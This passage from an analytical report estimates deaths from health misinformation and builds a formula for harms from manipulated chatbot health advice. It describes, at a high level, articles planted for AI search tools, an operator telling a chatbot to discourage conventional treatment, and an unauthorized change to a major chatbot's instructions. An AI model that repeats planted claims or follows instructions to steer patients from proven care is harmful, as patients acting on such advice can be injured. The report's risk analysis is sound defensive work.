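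In *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality*, Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues (2022) later examined the records of 795 of the patients, 84 of whom died. Of the 795, 82.1% had drunk alcohol recreationally and only 3.1% to prevent or treat COVID-19, while the reason was unknown for 11.2%. Iran heavily restricts alcohol, so patients had more reason to hide recreational drinking than to falsely report it.

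If the same percentages applied to all 800 deaths, about 25 people died because they drank alcohol to protect themselves against the virus. Counting every unknown case would raise the number to about 115. Both figures are far below 800, though they assume that people who died at home had the same motives as hospital patients.

The false belief could also have killed recreational drinkers by increasing demand for alcohol. At Tehran's main poisoning hospital, methanol cases rose from 78 in the year before the epidemic to 877 in the year after it began (*An interrupted time series analysis of hospital admissions due to alcohol intoxication*), so something about the epidemic made the problem much worse. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* reports that people bought ethanol as a disinfectant when sanitizer ran short, and that some sellers disguised methanol as ethanol. So some of the demand for alcohol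 came from sound advice to clean hands with it. Iran had also had a methanol outbreak in 2018, before COVID-19, with 768 patients and 96 deaths.

### Cancer posts and what people see now

The 2025 paper *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* cites estimates that about 30% of cancer posts on four large platforms contain misinformation, and that 77% of the posts containing misinformation could encourage patients to pursue harmful treatments. That would make about 23% of cancer posts potentially harmful. These figures describe the posts' content and don't show whether any patient acted on a post.

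The paper also says that rejecting proven treatment results in "up to 2.5 times shorter life expectancy" for some patients. This looks like a misreading of Johnson and colleagues' study, in which patients who chose alternative medicine died at 2.5 times the rate of those who had conventional treatment. That study didn't record where patients got the idea, so nobody can say how many of the deaths social media caused. Some of the patients may have rejected conventional medicine long before they saw misinformation on social media.

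The same paper reports that about 16% of Americans use social media to inform medical decisions, and cites a review estimating that up to 40% of health posts contain misinformation. *Investigating Online Discussions About Cancer Screening on Twitter (Subsequently Rebranded as X)*, published in August 2026, cites a figure of 44% for high-engagement cancer posts. Search engines reach far more people, 68% of adults a year in KFF's poll.

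Misinformation's share of posts can be very different from its share of views. In the Facebook data, low-credibility sites got only 5.1% of vaccine link views. But individual accounts can have large audiences. In July 2026, KFF described a physician with more than 600,000 followers who suggested that all flu vaccines would use mRNA technology the next season and urged people to avoid them. The actual recommendation covered one vaccine for adults aged 50 and over.

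Exposure to health misinformation doesn't necessarily lead to firm belief. Altman (2026), in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, writes that only "a sliver of the public" are committed believers in vaccine myths, and that false claims occasionally spread further when influential people and the media amplify them. Falling vaccination can still be expensive. HealthLeaders' *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244M price tag* (2026) reports 2,280 US measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. The $244 million estimate covers the outbreaks as a whole and doesn't separate misinformation from other reasons for missed vaccinations.

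### The channels compared

The confidence ratings in this table are judgments. The harm estimates shouldn't be added together, because deaths linked to Facebook would also count toward the total for all channels.

| Channel | Yearly reach | Effect per exposure | Best harm estimate | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media | 233 million US Facebook users in 2021, averaging about 12 vaccine link views each in three months | Vaccination intentions fall by 0 to 1.5 points per false post | About 3 million fewer Americans vaccinated, and perhaps 4,000 to 13,000 deaths | Moderate for intentions, low for deaths |
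| Search engines | 68% of US adults | 18 more harmful decisions per 100 after a page of mostly wrong results | None | Moderate for the laboratory effect, very low for real harm |
| Broadcast media and public figures | Most adults, but no count of those who hear false health claims | Unknown | More early COVID-19 deaths where a dismissive program was popular, but no reliable total | Low |
| Personal networks | Probably almost everyone | Unknown | None | Very low |
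| All channels, COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 | The whole population | Unknown | 45,000 deaths in the United States and 2,800 in Canada, if belief caused refusal | Low |
| Claims that alcohol protects against COVID-19, Iran in 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | About 25 to 115 deaths among people who drank it as protection, out of 800 | Low to moderate |

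## Estimating the harm from manipulated chatbot advice

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people are injured by manipulated chatbot advice. A rough estimate could come from the approach used for Facebook, which multiplies the number of people exposed by the effect on each. The calculation for chatbots needs more steps, because a manipulated answer does harm only if it reaches someone who asked a relevant question, changes what that person does, and goes uncorrected.

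### The harm model

Expected serious harms per year = N × q × m × f × (1 − c) × s

A serious harm is a death, a hospital admission or a lasting injury that would not have happened without the advice. The inputs are:

- N, the number of people who ask a chatbot about health in a year
- q, the share of them whose question the manipulation targets, such as people asking about cholesterol supplements
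- m, the chance that a targeted person gets a manipulated answer
- f, the added chance that the person acts on it, leaving out people who would have done the same anyway
- c, the chance that a doctor, a relative or the patient catches the mistake in time
- s, the chance of serious harm if nobody does

Some placeholder numbers show how the formula works:

50 million × 2% × 0.1% × 10% × 70% × 1% = 0.7

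In this estimate, one million of 50 million people ask a targeted question, and 1,000 of them get a manipulated answer. The answer leads 100 of them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and nobody stops 70 of those. At a 1% risk of serious harm each, that comes to 0.7 serious harms a year. If manipulators altered every targeted answer instead of 0.1% of them, the estimate would be 700 a year.

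### What is known about each input

N is the best-measured term in the estimate. Gallup put it at 25% of US adults, or about 66 million people, and Kikuchi and colleagues put it at 34%, or about 90 million.

The most useful source for q is *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot by topic. The two topics that mention supplements made up about 5% of the conversations, but both also cover other things, such as food safety and prescribed drugs, so the share about supplements is lower. However, q counts people, and a person may ask many questions in a year. If 1% of health conversations concerned a certain type of supplement, someone who had 20 health conversations would have an 18% chance of asking about it at least once.

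The value of m is mostly guesswork, because researchers have measured how chatbots respond to planted text but not how often patients' chatbots encounter it. Audits of the Pravda network found that chatbots repeated its claims 5% or 33% of the time, depending on the study. An attacker could succeed more often on a subject nobody else has written about. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes a Swedish researcher who invented an eye condition and planted it in bogus academic papers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all presented it as real and recommended seeing a specialist. However, few people would ask about a disease they had never heard of, so m is likely to be high and q low where planted text has little competition.

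The largest experiment that bears on f took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered outpatients a chatbot to use before their appointments, and compared 11,666 visits with and without the offer. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, but its advice was strongly slanted. It attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

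Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer lowered the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. If the offer had no effect on patients who didn't use the chatbot, using it lowered prescribing by 27 points and raised testing by 16.

Those are large effects, but 27 points is a high estimate for f. The doctors wrote the prescriptions, so a patient who went home without one was usually not going against a doctor's advice. The chatbot made no material difference to whether patients bought medicines or completed tests. The statin patient would have to stop a drug against her doctor's advice, which is harder. The trial of a vaccine chatbot for Chinese parents found a smaller effect, with 5 more parents in every 100 getting their daughter vaccinated or booking an appointment.

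Surveys of people who followed a chatbot's advice give higher figures. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Chen and colleagues describe the share who did so as a large majority. These people may already have been planning to do what the chatbot advised, so their answers are a poor guide to f.

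The Sichuan trial also complicates c, because the chatbot's advice took effect through the doctor, whom the formula treats as a safeguard. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Open-minded doctors may hear about more bad advice and go along with more of it.

For the statin patient, a doctor might prevent harm about 21% of the time, with a plausible range of 6% to 37%. Most of the probabilities used in that estimate were assumptions. Patients also catch some mistakes themselves, since Raynes and Maese report that 11% of recent users had received advice they considered unsafe. That figure doesn't show what share of unsafe answers patients catch, and it leaves out users who didn't notice that their advice was unsafe.

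The input s depends more than any other on what the manipulator recommends. It is about 0.002% a year for direct poisoning by supplements, about 3% over ten years for a patient at moderate risk who replaces a statin with supplements, and roughly 24% over five years for a patient who treats a curable cancer with alternative medicine alone.

### Three scenarios

Each cell below gives low, middle and high values for the United States. The middle value is labelled "measured" if someone has counted the quantity itself, "borrowed" if it comes from a study of something similar, and "assumed" if it is a guess. For c, the largest figure comes first because catching more mistakes means less harm.

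| Input | Planted articles promoting a supplement | Chatbot for people who distrust medicine | Brief compromise of a major provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 66 / 80 / 90 million, measured | 66 / 80 / 90 million, measured | 9 / 20 / 66 million, borrowed |
| q | 0.1% / 1% / 5%, assumed | 0.01% / 0.1% / 1%, assumed | 0.1% / 1% / 10%, assumed |
| m | 0.1% / 5% / 33%, borrowed | 40% / 90% / 100%, borrowed | 5% / 40% / 90%, borrowed |
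| f | 2% / 10% / 25%, borrowed | 1% / 5% / 15%, assumed | 2% / 5% / 15%, borrowed |
| c | 40% / 20% / 5%, assumed | 40% / 10% / 5%, assumed | 40% / 20% / 5%, assumed |
| s | 0.002% / 0.05% / 0.5%, borrowed | 0.05% / 0.5% / 3%, assumed | 0.01% / 0.1% / 1%, assumed |
| Serious harms | 0.00002 / 1.6 / 1,800 a year | 0.008 / 16 / 3,800 a year | 0.0005 / 3 / 8,500 per compromise |

In the planted-article scenario, the capsule's maker publishes an article written for AI search tools. Under the middle values, 40,000 people see the planted claim and 4,000 of them take the capsule because of it. Most of these 4,000 add it to what they already take and are not harmed. The middle value of s is roughly what we would expect if one in 20 of them stopped taking a statin for about three years.

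In the distrust scenario, a chatbot's operator tells it to discourage conventional treatment. The chatbot's audience would be small, at 80,000 people in the middle case and 900,000 in the high case. For comparison, the physician in KFF's report who urged people to avoid flu vaccines had more than 600,000 followers. But the operator controls every answer, so m could be close to the 88% that Modi and colleagues achieved.

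In the third scenario, an insider or intruder changes the instructions of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and it later said that more than 300 million do so each week. About 22% of the conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied came from the United States. If ChatGPT's share is similar, a compromise would reach about 9 million Americans in a day and 66 million in a week. The middle value of q covers questions about a single class of drugs, and the high value covers all questions about medicines and treatments, which make up about 10% of health conversations on Copilot.

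This last result is the number of harms per compromise, not per year. In 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorization, which shows that this can happen to a major chatbot, though the change concerned South African politics rather than medicine. If a similar change affecting medical advice had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add an average of 0.03 serious harms a year in the middle case and 85 in the high case.

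The six inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. If they vary independently, a standard approximation (adding the squares of their spreads on a logarithmic scale and taking the square root) narrows the ranges to 0.005 to 50 a year for planted articles, 0.4 to 370 a year for the distrust chatbot, and 0.06 to 130 per compromise of a provider. These ranges are still very wide, and they depend on the guesses in the table.

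### Which inputs matter most

Dividing each input's high value by its low one shows how much of the uncertainty it accounts for.

| Input | Planted articles | Distrust chatbot | Provider compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 7 times |
| q | 50 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| m | 330 times | 2.5 times | 18 times |
| f | 13 times | 15 times | 8 times |
| 1 − c | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
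| s | 250 times | 60 times | 100 times |

The estimated harm from planted articles depends almost entirely on how often chatbots repeat the planted claim and how dangerous the advice is. A better survey of how many people use chatbots would hardly change this estimate. For the distrust chatbot, the estimate depends most on the size of its audience.

How readily patients act on the advice affects the estimate less than these inputs do. Even if researchers knew f exactly, the highest and lowest estimates for planted articles could still differ by a factor of millions. Raising c from 20% to 60% through better checks by doctors would halve the harm, while a chatbot that ignored nine in ten planted articles would cut it by 90%.

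The manipulator partly determines the value of s. Someone who wants to sell capsules has no reason to tell customers to stop taking their statins, and has some reason not to, because an injured customer might sue. Someone who wants to do harm would choose the most dangerous advice that people might still follow. The planted-article estimates therefore fit manipulators who want money better than those who want to do harm.

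The manipulator also can't know who will read the advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analyzed 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another AI model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first on their own and then with the health details each user had mentioned in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that looked safe at first were rated unsafe once those details were included. A fasting plan may be harmless for a healthy adult but injure someone with an ulcer, so an average value of s can hide a small group at much higher risk.

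### Why belief-matching advice may not do more harm

Patients accept belief-matching advice more readily, but more of them would have acted on it anyway. This formula separates the two effects on f:

f = (1 − b) × k

Here b is the share of patients who would have acted without the advice, and k is the chance that the advice persuades a patient who would not have.

Suppose a chatbot advises patients who trust their statins to replace them with a capsule. If 2% would have switched anyway and the advice persuades 20% of the rest (k), f is about 20%. Now suppose the same advice goes to patients who already suspect that statins are harmful, 80% of whom would have switched anyway. If the advice's agreement with their belief raises k by 15 points to 35%, near the middle of the range of 8 to 22 points estimated from Landrum and colleagues' experiment, f is only 7%. The advice therefore changes the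 behavior of a far smaller share of these patients, even though they are much more likely to end up taking the capsule.

With these numbers, belief-matching advice has the larger effect only if fewer than 44% of the believers would have acted without it. The threshold rises if believers are less likely to let a doctor talk them out of acting. If doctors catch 48% of mistakes among patients who trust statins but only 5% among believers, belief-matching advice does more harm if fewer than about 69% of believers would have acted without it.

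So manipulated advice probably does the most harm to people who already lean toward it but haven't acted on it, like the statin patient before she throws her tablets away.

Agreement can increase m too. A patient who asks for "natural alternatives to statins" uses much the same words as the capsule's maker, so an AI search tool is more likely to find the maker's article than if she had asked whether statins are worth taking. And some people who would have stopped their statin eventually will stop sooner because a chatbot agreed with them, so the harm from those extra months without the drug is counterfactual.

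### How chatbots compare with existing channels

A manipulated chatbot answer probably changes more decisions per exposure than a social media post, because a conversation lasts longer than a glance at a headline and the person asked for the advice. Seeing a debunked claim on Facebook lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points, and a little over half of such lost intentions seem to have led to missed vaccinations. That is about 0.8 changed decisions per 100 exposures, compared with 5 to 10 per 100 manipulated answers in the middle scenarios. A page of mostly wrong search results changed even more decisions, though only in the laboratory.

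| Channel | Changed decisions per 100 exposures | Exposures | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine links on Facebook, early 2021 | Up to about 0.8 | 2.7 billion views in three months, including harmless links | Perhaps 4,000 to 13,000 US deaths |
| Search results that are mostly wrong | 18, in the laboratory | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planted supplement articles, middle case | 10 | 40,000 answers a year | 1.6 serious harms a year |
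| Distrust chatbot, middle case | 5 | 72,000 answers a year | 16 serious harms a year |
| Provider compromise, middle case | 5 | 80,000 answers per compromise | 3 serious harms per compromise |

Existing channels have a far greater total effect because they reach many more people. The *Chicago Tribune* article about the doctor who died after a vaccination got about 1,400 views for every manipulated answer in the planted-article scenario. The skeptical links on Facebook changed about 3 million decisions. Manipulated answers with an f of 10% would have to reach 30 million people to change as many, which is more than a third of the Americans who ask chatbots about health.

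The Facebook estimate comes from a pandemic year, when an unusual number of people had to make the same important decision. Existing channels probably do less harm in an ordinary year, so this comparison may make chatbots look less harmful than they should. But the estimate also covers only one subject on one platform, which biases the comparison against chatbots. Total deaths from COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 2021 may have reached 45,000.

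### Rare disasters and shared errors

There is good reason to worry more about manipulated advice than the middle cases alone would justify, because most of the expected harm could come from rare disasters. If planted articles have a 1% chance of causing the high case of 1,800 serious harms a year, that chance alone adds 18 a year to the average, more than ten times the middle estimate.

A new pandemic is the most obvious scenario in which manipulated advice could cause a very large number of deaths. Suppose that 30% of the 80 million people who ask chatbots about health asked about a new vaccine, 5% of them got a manipulated answer, and 5% of those turned the vaccine down because of it. If doctors then persuaded one in five of the people who had refused to get vaccinated, and each missed vaccination carried a 0.3% risk of death, about 140 people would die. If 90% of answers were manipulated,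 about 2,600 would die. The 0.3% is within the range of about 0.1% to 0.4% in the Facebook estimate.

Manipulated errors are also correlated across users, unlike ordinary ones. Ordinary mistakes depend partly on how a question is worded, as Andrew Bean of Oxford explains in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), so two people with the same illness can get different answers. Someone who alters a chatbot's instructions can give everyone the same wrong answer on the same day.

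Correlation in the bad advice patients receive doesn't change the expected number of harms, but it makes very bad years more likely. It also weakens some checks, because if a patient asks a friend to try the same question, the friend will get the same answer. But doctors and pharmacists can more easily notice a sudden run of patients with the same strange idea, which should shorten the episode.

The Sichuan trial suggests how a slant shared by chatbots can affect care. Chen and colleagues put the same patients' questions to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests much more freely than medicines. Patients who asked a second chatbot would therefore usually have heard the same message. Yet the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, and the slant may have prevented some unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Prescribing returned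 to normal as soon as the experiment ended, because the doctors hadn't changed their habits.

### Worse sources and good advice

Some patients would have found the same bad advice elsewhere. Without a chatbot, the statin patient might have read a supplement seller's website or joined a Facebook group. If another source would have persuaded half of the people whom a manipulated answer persuades, the estimated harm falls by half. This correction is reasonable, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in other inputs, which is a factor of 100.

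It's also unclear whether chatbots replace worse sources. In the Oxford-led trial, people who used their normal methods did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. The benefit of switching to a chatbot depends on what the patient used before.

Accurate advice also prevents harm. Raynes and Maese report that 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, twice the share who had received advice they thought unsafe. OpenAI's January report describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, the mother's blood pressure turned out to be dangerously high, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this example, and nobody knows how common such cases are.

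These benefits matter a great deal to whether people should ask chatbots about health, but they don't reduce the harm from a manipulated answer, because the person who gets one misses the good advice. In the middle case for planted articles, only 0.05% of people who ask about health get a manipulated answer in a year, so the quality of the other answers will almost certainly decide whether chatbots do more good than harm.

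### Checking the estimate against ordinary errors and known cases

Ordinary bad advice is far more common than manipulated advice is likely to be. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) tested four chatbots that are now old on 222 primary care questions. Physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a higher rate, 21% to 26% of conversations, partly because they scored each conversation by its worst answer. In every country they studied, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk answer. An AI model rated the answers in their study, and its ratings measure risk rather than actual injuries.

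Applying the same formula to ordinary errors gives a rough check on it. If half of 80 million Americans get a high-risk answer in a year, and f, c and s have the middle values from the planted-article scenario, the formula gives 1,600 serious harms a year, about 1,000 times as many as from the planted articles. Harm on that scale could quite possibly go unnoticed. Supplements cause about 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States, and researchers needed a dedicated study of hospital records to count them.

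Few individual cases are known, and they mostly concern ordinary errors. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. Another case is the man who ate sodium bromide. In October 2026, Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots, and none made the same mistake.

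Official-looking incident counts are a poor check on estimates of harm. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. OECD's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation* (2025) covers a laboratory study, yet the monitor classes it as an incident and lists the harm as physical injury. The monitor classes OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (2026) the same way, though it covers articles in two medical journals. A count of such entries would partly measure how often researchers publish.

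ECRI, an American patient safety organization, named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. In one of its examples, according to Digital Health Insights, ECRI staff asked a chatbot whether an electrode used in surgery could be placed over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which could cause burns, though no real patient was involved.

The lack of known victims of manipulated advice is therefore only weak evidence that the number is small. It counts against the high cases, since thousands of people harmed by the same product or the same week of bad answers would probably attract attention. But it can't distinguish between no victims and 16 a year, because a patient who has a heart attack three years after giving up her statin is unlikely to connect it with an article that a chatbot used.
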